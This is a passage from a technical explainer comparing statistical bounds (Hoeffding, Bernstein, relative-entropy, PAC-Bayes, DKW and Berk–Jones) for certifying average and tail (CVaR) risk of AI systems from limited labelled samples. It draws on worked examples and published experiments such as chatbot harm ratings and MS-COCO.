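The table below gives the number of labels at which the bound falls to twice the true risk p. The counts are for yes/no losses, δ = 0.05 and samples whose observed failure rate equals p. The last column comes from *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) and is for a stronger guarantee.

| True risk p | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Relative entropy | Exact binomial | Li and Long, four candidates |
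|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38 | 98 | 33 | 25 | 201 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 203 | 82 | 50 | 571 |
| 0.02 | 3,745 | 1,047 | 473 | 300 | 4,076 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 2,100 | 961 | 600 | 8,917 |

Hoeffding's count grows as 1/p² because its margin has to shrink to p, and halving a margin takes four times the labels. The other counts grow roughly as 1/p. For small p, kl(p‖2p) is close to (1 − ln 2)p, or 0.31p, so the relative-entropy bound needs about 9.8/p labels. The exact binomial counts correspond to five or six failures in every row, so for bounding the failure rate within a factor of two, the number of failures in the sample matters more than the number of labels.

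The failure rate in a real sample is often higher than p, so these counts are too low for planning. With 600 labels and a true rate of 1%, the exact bound is at or below 2% only about 61% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes about 1,275 labels, and with that many the bound is still at or below 2% if the sample contains up to 17 failures.

### A certificate for every sample size

Li and Long's 8,917 labels at a risk of 0.01 are more than nine times the relative-entropy count, although their bound also uses kl. Their count is higher because their certificate must hold even if a developer compares several recipes for answering questions, looks at the results after every label, stops at any time and reports whichever recipe looks best. Each recipe has its own prompt, number of sampled answers and voting rule.

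The certificate is a *PAC-Bayes* bound. Before any labels come in, the developer divides a total weight of 1 among the candidates, and the bound then adds ln(1/weight) for the one selected. With M equally weighted recipes this is ln M. The whole condition is

n·kl(R̂‖R) ≤ ln M + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√n) + ln(n(n + 1)).

The last term is needed for the bound to hold whenever sampling stops. The proof allots a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) to each sample size n, and these add up to δ over all n. The ln(2√n) comes from a general inequality that also makes the bound hold for mixtures of recipes.

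At n = 8,917 and M = 4, the four terms are 1.4, 3.0, 5.2 and 18.2, which add up to 27.8. A bound for one recipe and a sample size fixed in advance has only the second term, 3.0. Dividing 27.8 and 3.0 by kl(0.01‖0.02) = 0.00312 gives the two label counts. Using 24 recipes instead of four raises the count at this risk only from 8,917 to 9,546.

A test on school mathematics problems suggests that a bound can allow stopping at any time and still be nearly as tight as one with a fixed sample size. Li and Long had GPT-4.1 mini answer 659 calibration problems with known answers and selected, from four recipes, the one that takes the majority answer of five attempts. It got 3.9% of those problems wrong, and 3.9% of 660 further problems. Their certificate, which allows stopping at any time, gave an upper bound of 0.109. A relative-entropy bound for the same four recipes, with the sample size fixed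 in advance, gave 0.066. A sequence of empirical Bernstein bounds that also allows stopping at any time gave 0.067.

The certificate can still reduce the number of labels needed when the target is loose. A developer who only wanted a bound of 0.15 could have stopped this test after 153 problems. But when a single system is tested with a sample size chosen beforehand and the observed failure rate is 2%, Li and Long's formula gives a bound of 0.30 at 50 labels and 0.037 at 5,000. Hoeffding's bound is lower at 50 labels and about the same at 5,000.

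PAC-Bayes bounds can also use the training data, so no labels have to be set aside. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) do this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* for models that decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Their bound grows with the number of bits needed to describe how fine-tuning changed the model. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they make the change simple enough to describe in 80 bits. By their formula, those 80 bits still add about 63 to the right-hand side, whereas the whole right-hand side is 3.0 when the labels are fresh. If the model made no errors on 1,000 training labels, the bound on its error rate would be about 6.8%, compared with 0.3% for no errors on 1,000 fresh labels. The method is therefore most attractive when labels are so scarce that all of them are needed for training.

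### A comparison on 716 configurations

How much the choice of bound matters depends on the losses that real systems produce. Kotte compared Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds on six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models extracted names from text, answered factual questions, took multiple-choice tests and filled in structured records, using eight datasets. A confidence score determined which answers to release, and the bound had to show that the average loss of the released answers stayed below a target. Kotte tried up to six scores and targets of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, for a total of 716 configurations.

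He used 60% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, with δ = 0.10. A configuration counted as certified if the bound approved at least one cut-off. Hoeffding certified 51 configurations, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did, and betting certified every configuration that Bernstein did. Five random splits of the data all gave the same order.

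Nearly all of the improvement came from configurations with consistently small losses. Of the 88 with an observed variance below 0.1, Hoeffding certified 47, Bernstein 65 and betting 72. Of the other 628, they certified 4, 7 and 8, respectively. Most of those 628 made too many errors for a tighter bound to help much. Where all three bounds succeeded, the share of answers withheld fell slightly, from 7.6% with Hoeffding to 6.9% with Bernstein and 6.2% with betting.

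The differences were larger when labels were scarce. Kotte repeated the comparison with smaller and larger shares of the data for calibration, averaging over three splits:

| Share used for calibration | Hoeffding certifies | Bernstein certifies | Betting certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |

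Betting with 25% of the data certified more configurations than Hoeffding with 70%. The dataset of structured records, which has 600 examples, helps explain why. A tenth of it is 60 labels. If all 60 outputs were perfect, the lowest limits the bounds could support at δ = 0.10 would be 0.158 for Hoeffding, 0.118 for Bernstein and 0.080 for betting, so only betting could meet a target of 0.10. The exact minimum for 60 perfect outputs is 0.038, so even the betting limit is more than twice as high as necessary.

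At looser targets the order changes. With a target of 0.30, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. With a target of 0.40, the counts were 57, 55 and 48. A loose target allows cut-offs where the observed error is 20% or more. Yes/no losses then have a variance not far below 1/4, so Bernstein's square-root term is only a little smaller than Hoeffding's, and its last term still adds to the bound.

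In one case, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 222 trivia questions above the cut-off, with an error rate of 0.216. Hoeffding's bound was 0.298, which met the target of 0.30, while Bernstein's was 0.316 and failed, as did the betting bound. The relative-entropy bound also passed. By that inequality, if the true error rate were 0.30, the probability of observing an error rate this low would be at most 0.019, well below δ = 0.10. This case therefore gives little reason to prefer Hoeffding's bound, since relative entropy passes whenever Hoeffding does.

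Kotte also ran the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, though he leaves it out of his main comparison. It accepts a cut-off that passes either the relative-entropy test or a test based on the binomial probability, which is multiplied by e (about 2.72) so that the test remains valid for partial losses. The bound certified 94 configurations, including all those that the other three bounds certified.

Hoeffding–Bentkus made a few more errors on the test data. Over five splits, the average loss there exceeded the target in 6 of its 479 certifications, compared with 1 of 261 for Hoeffding, 1 of 361 for Bernstein and 1 of 409 for betting. Kotte prefers the bounds with fewer errors. But δ = 0.10 allows a much higher failure rate than any of these, so a developer who has already chosen that δ has little reason to give up the extra certifications from Hoeffding–Bentkus.

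The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Its counts need some caution because the 716 configurations share the same few models and datasets, so they are far from independent. When Kotte resampled the configurations, the 95% interval for the count was 38 to 65 with Hoeffding and 64 to 96 with betting. Many of the certifications come from the structured records, which follow templates and may be unusually easy. An earlier version of the code searched the cut-offs without the stopping rule that makes the guarantee valid. Kotte corrected the main results, but some appendix tables still contain values from the original run.

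## Why does a bound on the tail need more labels than a bound on the average?

Every label contributes to an average, but only the worst tenth of them contribute to the CVaR at level 0.9. At level β, a sample of n labels contains about n(1 − β) cases from the tail. Fifty labels therefore include about five tail cases at β = 0.9, and usually one or none at β = 0.99.

Five is only the expected number of cases from the true worst tenth in a sample of 50, and the actual number falls between two and eight in about nine out of ten samples. In the three-value example (losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01), 61% of such samples contain no severe reply. The observed CVaR, which is the average of the five largest losses, is then at most 0.5, although the true value is 0.55. If a rater changes one of those five marks from offensive to severe, the observed CVaR rises by 0.1, while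 the observed average rises by only 0.01.

The number of extra labels depends heavily on the bound. Suppose the developer wants an upper bound within 0.05 of the truth, with δ = 0.05, and the sample frequencies equal the true ones. Hoeffding's bound on the average then needs 600 labels, and the corresponding bound on the CVaR needs 14,979, about 25 times as many. With relative-entropy bounds, the average needs 210 labels and the CVaR needs 961, which is less than five times as many.

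### Shifting the whole loss distribution

The most common bound on CVaR starts from an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published in 1956. Let F(x) be the share of all cases with a loss of at most x, and F̂(x) the same share in the calibration set. The one-sided DKW inequality limits how far F̂ can exceed F anywhere:

P( F̂(x) − F(x) > ε for some x ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Massart proved in 1990 that no constant is needed in front of the exponential, as long as the right-hand side is at most 1/2. Setting it equal to δ gives

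ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, F(x) is at least F̂(x) − ε at every x at once. The margin ε is the same as Hoeffding's, 0.055 for 500 labels.

The CVaR is the average of the loss quantiles from β up to 1, so the developer can bound it by bounding each quantile. The true u-quantile is no higher than the observed quantile at u + ε. With 500 labels, for instance, the true 0.9-quantile is at most the observed 0.955-quantile. This works until u + ε reaches 1. Above that point the sample has no higher quantile to offer, and the developer has to assume the largest possible loss, here 1. Averaging the pieces gives

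CVaR ≤ [(1 − β − ε) × A + ε × 1] / (1 − β),

where A is the average of the worst 1 − β − ε share of the observed losses.

In the three-value example with 500 labels, the worst tenth consists of 5.5 percentage points of replies with an assumed loss of 1, one point of observed severe replies, and 3.5 points of observed offensive replies. The bound is (0.0547 + 0.01 + 0.0353 × 0.5)/0.1, or 0.82. The developer would have observed a CVaR of 0.82 if about 27 of the 440 harmless replies had been severe.

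With this method, the same ε covers every quantile. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use it to bound averages, quantiles and CVaR from one set of computer simulations without dividing δ among them. They also point out a difficulty with quantiles. If exactly 90% of replies are harmless and the rest are offensive, the VaR at 0.9 is 0, but its DKW bound is 0.5 in at least 95% of samples, however large they are. CVaR avoids this problem because a small shift in the distribution can change it only slightly.

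Protecting the whole distribution makes the bound less precise. Snell and colleagues tested a constant-width band of this kind on image and text classification, with 500 labels in each of 1,000 trials and δ = 0.05. At least part of the true distribution fell outside the band in about 3% of trials, but the risk measure they wanted to bound, an average of the quantiles between 0.6 and 0.9, never exceeded its guarantee.

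### When the DKW bound is vacuous

The DKW bound replaces nε of the n labels, all harmless, with imagined severe ones. For δ = 0.05, nε is about 1.22√n. With 100 labels, that is about 12 replacements, but the worst tenth contains only ten labels. The imagined labels therefore fill the worst tenth, and the bound is 1 whatever the raters said.

In general, the bound is vacuous whenever ε is at least 1 − β. To get below 1, the developer needs

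n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2(1 − β)²).

This is 150 labels at β = 0.9, 600 at 0.95 and 14,979 at 0.99.

The true minimum is much lower than the DKW count. If all n labels are harmless, then by the zero-failure rule at most 1 − δ^(1/n) of all cases cause any loss, so the CVaR is at most that share divided by 1 − β. With β = 0.9, this bound first falls below 1 at 29 labels, the same minimum as for the VaR. This minimum grows roughly as 1/(1 − β), while the DKW count grows as the square of that.

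| Level β | Cases in the tail per 1,000 labels | Minimum for any method | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 299 | 14,979 |

Passing the DKW threshold doesn't help much at first. With 150 harmless labels and β = 0.9, the bound is 0.999. Lowering it to 0.5 takes 600 harmless labels, compared with 59 under the zero-failure rule.

### Turning the tail into an average

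Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula offers a way to use the tighter bounds for averages. It expresses the CVaR as a minimum over all numbers t, so any single t gives an upper limit:

CVaR ≤ t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/(1 − β),

where X is the loss. The reason is simple. No loss is larger than t plus its excess over t. Averaged over the worst tenth, the losses are therefore at most t plus the average excess there. The total excess in the worst tenth can't be more than the total excess in all cases, and dividing that total by a tenth of the cases gives the second term.

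The developer fixes t before looking at the labels, computes the excess for each label, and puts an upper confidence bound on the average excess, which gives a bound on the CVaR. The excess lies between 0 and 1 − t, so uncertainty about its average, measured as a share of that range, is multiplied by (1 − t)/(1 − β) in the CVaR bound.

In the three-value example with t = 0.5, only severe replies have an excess, and it is always 0.5. If p is the share of severe replies, the limit becomes

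0.5 + 0.5p/0.1 = 0.5 + 5p,

which is exactly 0.55 at p = 0.01. The developer now only has to bound a failure rate of 1%, and can use the exact binomial bound. This table compares it with the DKW bound and with an empirical Bernstein bound on the same failure rate, again with δ = 0.05 and sample frequencies equal to the true ones:

| Labels | DKW | Empirical Bernstein, t = 0.5 | Exact binomial, t = 0.5 |
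|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

With 100 labels and one severe reply among them, the exact binomial bound on p is 0.0466, which gives a CVaR bound of 0.5 + 5 × 0.0466 = 0.73. The Bernstein bound on p is 0.124, which gives a CVaR bound of 1.12. This is uninformative because the CVaR cannot exceed 1. The exact bound with 500 labels is closer to the true value than the DKW bound with 5,000.

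A real sample may not match the true frequencies exactly. The exact binomial bound is 0.65 if none of the 100 replies is severe and 0.81 if two are. About 8% of samples contain three or more severe replies and give an even higher bound.

Hoeffding's bound on p would give 0.82 at 500 labels and 0.64 at 5,000, the same as DKW. This is no accident. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the excess gives

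t + [average observed excess + (1 − t)ε]/(1 − β),

and the lowest value of this expression over all t is always equal to the DKW bound. DKW therefore amounts to Hoeffding's inequality with permission to choose t after seeing the labels, and it takes no account of the variance either.

That explains the two ratios given earlier. To bring the CVaR bound down to 0.60, the developer has to show that p is at most 0.02, twice its true value, so the label counts are the same as those given earlier for a true risk of 0.01. The counts grow with 1/(1 − β) because tail cases are scarce, and the DKW count has an extra factor of 1/(1 − β) because the DKW bound doesn't account for the small variance of the excess.

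### How much depends on the choice of t

The exact binomial column is favourable partly because t = 0.5 is the best possible choice for this distribution. Even if the developer knows the distribution perfectly, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.60 with t = 0.25 and 0.73 with t = 0.7, so more labels can't bring the bound below these values.

A value of t that suits one system may also be poor for a better one. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot until only 3% of replies are offensive and 1% are still severe. The true CVaR is now 0.25, but the limit at t = 0.5 remains 0.55, because offensive replies have no excess over 0.5, so having fewer of them doesn't lower it. At t = 0, the limit is the average loss divided by 0.1, or exactly 0.25.

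The developer can't compute the binomial bound for many values of t and report the lowest, since each value is another chance to be wrong. But when ratings come in a few steps, there are few values to try. The best t is always one of the possible losses, and t = 1 gives the vacuous bound, which leaves 0 and 0.5 here. The developer can compute a bound for each with δ = 0.025 and use the lower one. At t = 0.5, the smaller δ raises the exact binomial bound from 0.73 to 0.77 with 100 labels, and from 0.60 to 0.62 with 500. For finer scales, the developer can choose t using a small set of earlier labels kept out of the calibration set.

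The second favourable condition is that the excess takes only two values. If raters could also give marks of 0.7 or 0.9, the excess would take more than two values and the exact binomial bound wouldn't apply, but the relative-entropy bound would. For the same average excess, it gives 0.78, 0.63 and 0.57 at the three sample sizes, which is still much better than DKW. A betting bound could also be used.

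### Inequalities written for CVaR

Statisticians have also derived bounds for CVaR directly. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that the usual estimate converges exponentially fast when losses are bounded. For losses between 0 and 1, his upper bound adds

√(5·ln(3/δ)/((1 − β)n))

to the observed CVaR. The tail share 1 − β is under the square root, so the label count grows only as 1/(1 − β), but the constants are large. With δ = 0.05 and observed losses close to 0, the bound falls below 1 from 205 labels at β = 0.9, 410 at 0.95 and 2,048 at 0.99. DKW needs fewer labels in the first case and more in the other two.

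Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, compared new bounds with Brown's. Their upper bound is the DKW bound written in terms of the order statistics. With Z₁ to Zₙ as the sorted losses and Zₙ₊₁ = 1 as the largest possible loss, it is

1 − (1/(1 − β)) × Σ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) × max(i/n − ε − β, 0), summed over i = 1, …, n.

The bound starts at 1, and only gaps between neighbouring losses near the top of the sample lower it. In the three-value example with 500 labels, the only gap that counts is between 0.5 and 1, after the 495th loss. It lowers the bound by 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.0547 − 0.9)/0.1, or 0.18, which again gives 0.82.

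The upper bound can be looser than Brown's, although *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes these bounds as tighter. Thomas and Learned-Miller found it tighter in most of their experiments but noted that it can be looser, because its margin grows as 1/(1 − β) and Brown's only as the square root of that. With δ = 0.05, the DKW bound is always at least as tight as Brown's when the tail share is above about 7%. Below that, which bound is tighter depends on the losses. Brown's bound also requires a continuous loss, so it can't be used with ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1.

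*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) goes further by also reducing the problem of estimating a CVaR to estimating an average. In its inequality for losses between 0 and 1, the CVaR appears under the square root where earlier bounds had the full range of the loss. The main term therefore shrinks when the tail is mild, much as the main term in Bernstein's inequality shrinks with the variance. Because the unknown CVaR is on both sides of the inequality, the developer has to rearrange it before computing the bound.

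### The largest possible loss

All of these upper bounds for bounded losses require knowing the largest possible loss. The bound in the formula above starts from that loss, which is why it matters. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) wrote that their upper bound did not depend on the largest possible loss and would do well when that loss was large but rare. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, explaining that the bound does not depend on the *smallest* possible loss.

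Suppose raters may also give a mark of 2 for a catastrophic reply, and none of the 500 replies gets one. The observed CVaR is still 0.55, but the DKW bound rises from 0.82 to 1.37 because it is now computed as if more than half of the worst tenth had losses of 2. The relative-entropy bound with t = 0.5 rises only from 0.63 to 0.71. Adding an extreme category to the rating scale therefore raises the bound even if raters never use it.

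If losses have no maximum, no number of labels is enough without an assumption about the tail. A loss that occurs once in 10,000 cases is missing from 95% of samples of 500, yet it adds about a thousandth of its size to the CVaR at 0.9, and that size has no limit. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that large losses become rare at least as fast as under a bell curve. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) also covers heavier tails, using a milder condition on the moments of the loss and truncating very large observations before averaging. The calibration labels can't confirm such assumptions, because they concern losses that nobody has seen. Human ratings avoid this problem because their scale has a maximum.

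The problem disappears if the tail of interest is at the other end. Budde and colleagues define CVaR as the average of the *lowest* outcomes, which is natural for rewards. In a model of coupon collecting, their interval for the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes ran from 4.56 to 10.14 after 100 simulations and from 7.28 to 9.21 after 1,000. They could not give an upper limit for the ordinary average of the same outcomes, because the model sets no maximum.

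### What tail certificates have required in practice

Snell and colleagues applied a constant-width band to the CVaR at 0.9 of a system that lists the objects in a photo. They had 500 labelled photos and 500 candidate thresholds, and divided δ = 0.05 equally among the thresholds. That raises ε from 0.055 to 0.096, so the bound would be 0.96 even if every observed loss were 0. Their guarantee averaged 0.971, while the actual CVaR was about 0.23. A second version used DKW separately at 50 quantile levels, which required dividing δ again, and its guarantee was 1.0. The threshold it chose had an actual CVaR of 0.5, probably because every candidate looked equally bad. Berk–Jones bounds, which narrow the band near the top of the distribution, did much better on the same data.

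Samples can be much larger when no person has to label them. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had language models write new rules for tasks such as packing virtual machines onto servers. They ran each new rule and the existing one on the same workloads and recorded the difference in cost, new minus old. If the CVaR of this difference is negative at β = 0.95, the new rule lowers the average cost over the 5% of workloads where it compares worst with the old one, and so over all workloads too.

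To certify this with δ = 0.01, they used the DKW bound, which needs 23,026 workloads for an ε of 0.01. They ran about 28,000 for each task, enough to certify 24 of 35 rules. But even then, ε is 0.009, so the assumed worst case still makes up 18% of the worst 5%.

The maximum therefore decided some of the results. In one task, a program picks server locations that keep the total distance to clients low. Three of the five generated programs compare their answer with the existing rule's and return the better one, so their largest possible increase in cost is 0. For the other two, Karimi and colleagues could only show that the increase is at most 134,000. This adds about 24,300 to the bound, while the average gain over the worst 5% of workloads was less than 800, or 0.57% of the existing rule's cost. Karimi and colleagues certified three of the five programs. In a case like this, a fallback that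 prevents any increase in cost helps more than thousands of additional workloads.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, shows how a tail limit can look harder to meet than it is. He studied assistants that answer a request from stored responses when a classifier is confident enough, and counted each wrong answer as a loss of 1. His CVaR bound covers the worst 20% of cases and divides Hoeffding's margin by 0.2. He set δ = 0.10 and split it among 100 cut-offs. With 134 or 549 labels, no cut-off met even the loosest target, 0.20. At 549 labels, the margin alone is 0.40. In a larger test with 11,250 labels, simulated confidence scores and a target of 0.10, the assistant could answer 19.1% of requests from storage under the CVaR bound, compared with 93.2% under a Hoeffding bound on the average.

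For yes/no losses, though, the CVaR is the failure rate divided by the tail share, up to a maximum of 1. A limit of 0.10 on the worst 20% is therefore the same as a limit of 0.02 on the failure rate. Basu's results confirm this, since the Hoeffding bound with a target of 0.02 also lets the assistant answer 19.1% of requests from storage. The developer can therefore use the exact binomial bound for the tail limit. In Basu's test with 549 labels, that bound allowed 59.1% at the same target of 0.02. Part of the gain comes from testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, which avoids splitting δ.

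## How much do order-statistic and Berk–Jones bounds save?

A DKW bound on the CVaR is wide because it allows the same error at every quantile, a margin that suits the middle of the loss distribution but is far too large for the top. Bounds that use the order statistics, the observed losses sorted from smallest to largest, allow less error where the sample is more precise. In the three-value example with 500 labels, they lower the bound on the CVaR at 0.9 from 0.82 to about 0.65. The DKW bound needs more than 3,000 labels to reach the same value.

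### How precisely a sorted loss marks its quantile

Some share of all cases has a loss at or below the i-th smallest of the n sampled losses. The developer can't observe this share, but knows how it varies from sample to sample. It follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution for any loss distribution without jumps.

To see why, replace every loss with its rank in the whole population, written as a number between 0 and 1. A randomly drawn case is equally likely to have any rank. The i-th smallest of n such ranks is at most u exactly when at least i of the n ranks are at most u, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. The beta distribution expresses the same probability as a function of u. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, give its mean and variance:

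mean = i/(n + 1), variance = i(n − i + 1)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The variance is largest in the middle and shrinks towards both ends. With 500 labels, the share of cases below the 250th loss has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the share below the largest loss.

Human ratings are discrete, so many of the sorted losses are tied. Ties can only increase the share of cases at or below a given loss, so a lower bound on that share is still valid, though somewhat conservative.

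For a sample of 500, the calculation behind the zero-failure rule shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.6% of all cases are worse than the worst case in the sample. DKW's bound on that share is 5.5%, about nine times as high.

### A bound on one chosen quantile

To bound the VaR, the developer needs only one order statistic. The k-th smallest loss fails as an upper bound on the β-quantile only if at least k of the n losses fall below that quantile. The developer picks the smallest k for which this has probability at most δ under a binomial distribution with success rate β.

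With 500 labels, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, k is 462, so the order-statistic bound is the 39th-largest loss, while the DKW bound is the 23rd-largest. If raters marked 30 of the 500 replies as severe (loss 1) and the rest as harmless (loss 0), the order-statistic bound on the VaR would be 0 and the DKW bound would be 1.

This bound holds for one quantile that the developer chose in advance. The CVaR at 0.9 is an average over all quantiles from 0.9 up, so it needs bounds that hold simultaneously. The developer can bound a grid of quantiles separately and divide δ among them, or bound them all at once with a statistic that Berk and Jones published in 1979.

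### The Berk–Jones statistic

The statistic measures how badly a proposed loss distribution fits the sample. For an upper bound on risk, the error to guard against is a sample that looks too good, with more low losses than there should be. Let Zᵢ be the i-th smallest loss and F(Zᵢ) the share of all cases that the proposed distribution places at or below it. The observed share is i/n. The best-known form of the statistic compares the two using the same relative entropy as the bound on an average loss:

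R = max over i of n·kl(i/n‖F(Zᵢ)), counting only those i where F(Zᵢ) is below i/n.

Each term is the logarithm of a binomial likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the observed share explains the count of low losses than the proposed share does. The statistic is the largest of these terms.

The other form turns each deviation into a probability:

M = min over i of P(Bᵢ ≤ F(Zᵢ)), where Bᵢ follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution.

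A small M means that at least one sorted loss would be very unlikely under the proposed distribution. As Moscovich and colleagues explain, Berk and Jones defined both statistics and intended R to approximate M, because beta probabilities were hard to compute at the time. R became known as the Berk–Jones statistic, and M got much less attention, though computers can now calculate it easily. Snell and colleagues use M in quantile risk control.

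To turn M into a bound, the developer finds the critical value s that M falls below with probability δ when the proposed distribution is the true one. This value depends only on n and δ, because the ranks are uniform whatever the loss. The developer then keeps every distribution for which M is at least s. For each sorted loss, the lowest share that any of these distributions allows is the s-quantile of that loss's beta distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, these shares limit the true loss distribution from below at every loss at once. This gives an upper limit on every quantile, and the CVaR bound follows from these limits as it does with DKW.

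With 500 labels and δ = 0.05, s is about 0.0014. In the three-value example, five of the 500 replies are severe. If 4% of all replies were severe, the probability of seeing five or fewer in the sample would be 0.00006, which is below s, so the bound rules out that rate. At 3%, the probability is 0.0025, which is above s, so the bound allows that rate. The highest rate the bound allows is 3.16%, so the CVaR is at most 0.5 + 5 × 0.0316, or about 0.66.

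Dividing δ = 0.05 by 0.0014 gives about 36, so protecting all 500 order statistics together requires no stricter a bound on each than splitting δ equally among 36 of them. This is because neighbouring order statistics tend to be too low in the same samples.

The Berk–Jones band is narrower than DKW only towards the two ends of the distribution, starting at roughly the 83rd percentile at the upper end. Near the median it is wider, allowing an error of about 6.8 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for DKW. The appendix of *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026), which offers both kinds of band, contrasts the constant width of DKW with a Berk–Jones width that depends on the loss.

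Owen first inverted the Berk–Jones statistic into confidence bands in 1995, according to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023). That paper also describes a later version by Dümbgen and Wellner, which improves on Owen's bands by subtracting a correction from the relative entropy before taking the maximum.

Computing s takes time proportional to n². Zollo and colleagues point out that the developer need only do this once for each n and δ, and can then reuse the band for every system prompt under test.

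### Spending δ only on the tail

A developer who cares only about the worst tenth has no use for a limit on the median. Snell and colleagues therefore propose a truncated version of M that ignores the lower order statistics:

M = min over i ≥ k of P(Bᵢ ≤ F(Zᵢ)).

Dropping the lowest order statistics leaves fewer limits that can fail, so the critical value s rises and the remaining limits become tighter. The first order statistic kept, k, is the first whose limit reaches β. With 500 labels and β = 0.9, this keeps roughly the 35 largest losses and raises s from 0.0014 to about 0.008. A two-sided version also drops the highest order statistics, for a developer who wants to limit only a range of quantiles, such as 0.85 to 0.95.

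The following table gives bounds on the CVaR at 0.9 for the three-value example, where the true CVaR is 0.55. As before, δ = 0.05 and the sample frequencies match the true ones. The Berk–Jones values are approximate. The last column repeats the exact binomial bound with t = 0.5, which in effect uses a single order statistic.

| Labels | DKW | Berk–Jones | Truncated Berk–Jones | Exact binomial, t = 0.5 |
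|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

DKW needs about 3,200 labels to match the Berk–Jones bound at 500, and more than 5,000 to match the truncated version. The exact binomial bound is still lower, but unlike the truncated bound, it requires a good choice of t before labelling and an excess loss that takes only two values.

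The savings are also large at the smallest sample sizes. If every label is harmless, the DKW bound on the CVaR at 0.9 first falls below 1 at 150 labels, and the Berk–Jones bound at about 55. The truncated Berk–Jones bound falls below 1 at 29 labels, the minimum for any method, because at that size it uses only the largest loss and assigns all of δ to it.

Truncation makes the band less useful if the developer later wants to limit something else, such as the average loss. The band's only upper bound on quantiles below β is the k-th loss, so the resulting bound on the average is much worse.

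### The MS-COCO experiment

Snell and colleagues tested order-statistic and Berk–Jones bounds in the same experiment in which a constant-width band gave a CVaR guarantee of 0.971. The system had to detect 80 kinds of object in photos from the MS-COCO collection. It listed every kind that an existing neural network scored above a threshold. The loss for a photo was one minus the average of the share of present kinds that the system listed and the share of absent kinds that it left out. Both missed and falsely listed objects therefore raised the loss.

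In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 2,000 photos at random, 500 for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They computed a bound for each of 500 evenly spaced thresholds and chose the threshold with the lowest bound. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the thresholds left 0.0001 for each.

The table shows the average guarantees. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band has constant width, like the DKW band. "DKW at separate levels" applies the DKW inequality at chosen quantile levels, and "separate order statistics" applies the binomial rule at chosen quantile levels. Both methods use one level for the VaR, ten for the range and 50 for the CVaR, and divide δ again among the levels.

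| Bound | Average loss | VaR at 0.9 | Average of quantiles 0.85 to 0.95 | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW at separate levels | – | 0.287 | 0.744 | 1.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.142 | 0.287 | 0.581 | 0.971 |
| Separate order statistics | – | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.454 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.088 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.453 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | – | – | 0.182 | 0.419 |
| Lowest actual loss on the test photos | 0.048 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.207 |

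The choice of bound matters most for the CVaR. With the same 500 labels, the constant-width band guarantees almost nothing, while the truncated Berk–Jones bound guarantees 0.419.

For the VaR, a single order statistic gave the best guarantee, because it applied all of δ to one quantile. At δ = 0.0001, it used the 27th-largest loss as the bound, while Berk–Jones used roughly the 22nd-largest and DKW the third-largest.

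For the CVaR, the grid of 50 order statistics did as well as the full Berk–Jones bound. This is because each order statistic on the grid has a failure probability of 0.0001/50 = 0.000002, which is about the same as the Berk–Jones critical value. A developer without Berk–Jones software can therefore get most of the benefit using only binomial probabilities.

A better guarantee didn't always produce a better system. The thresholds selected by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and truncated Berk–Jones bounds had actual CVaRs of 0.228 and 0.207, even though their guarantees were 0.55 apart. The choice between these two bounds hardly matters if the developer only wants a good threshold, but it does matter if the developer has to show that the threshold meets a limit. With a target of 0.50, a developer using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound would have had to reject a threshold whose actual CVaR was less than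 half the target.

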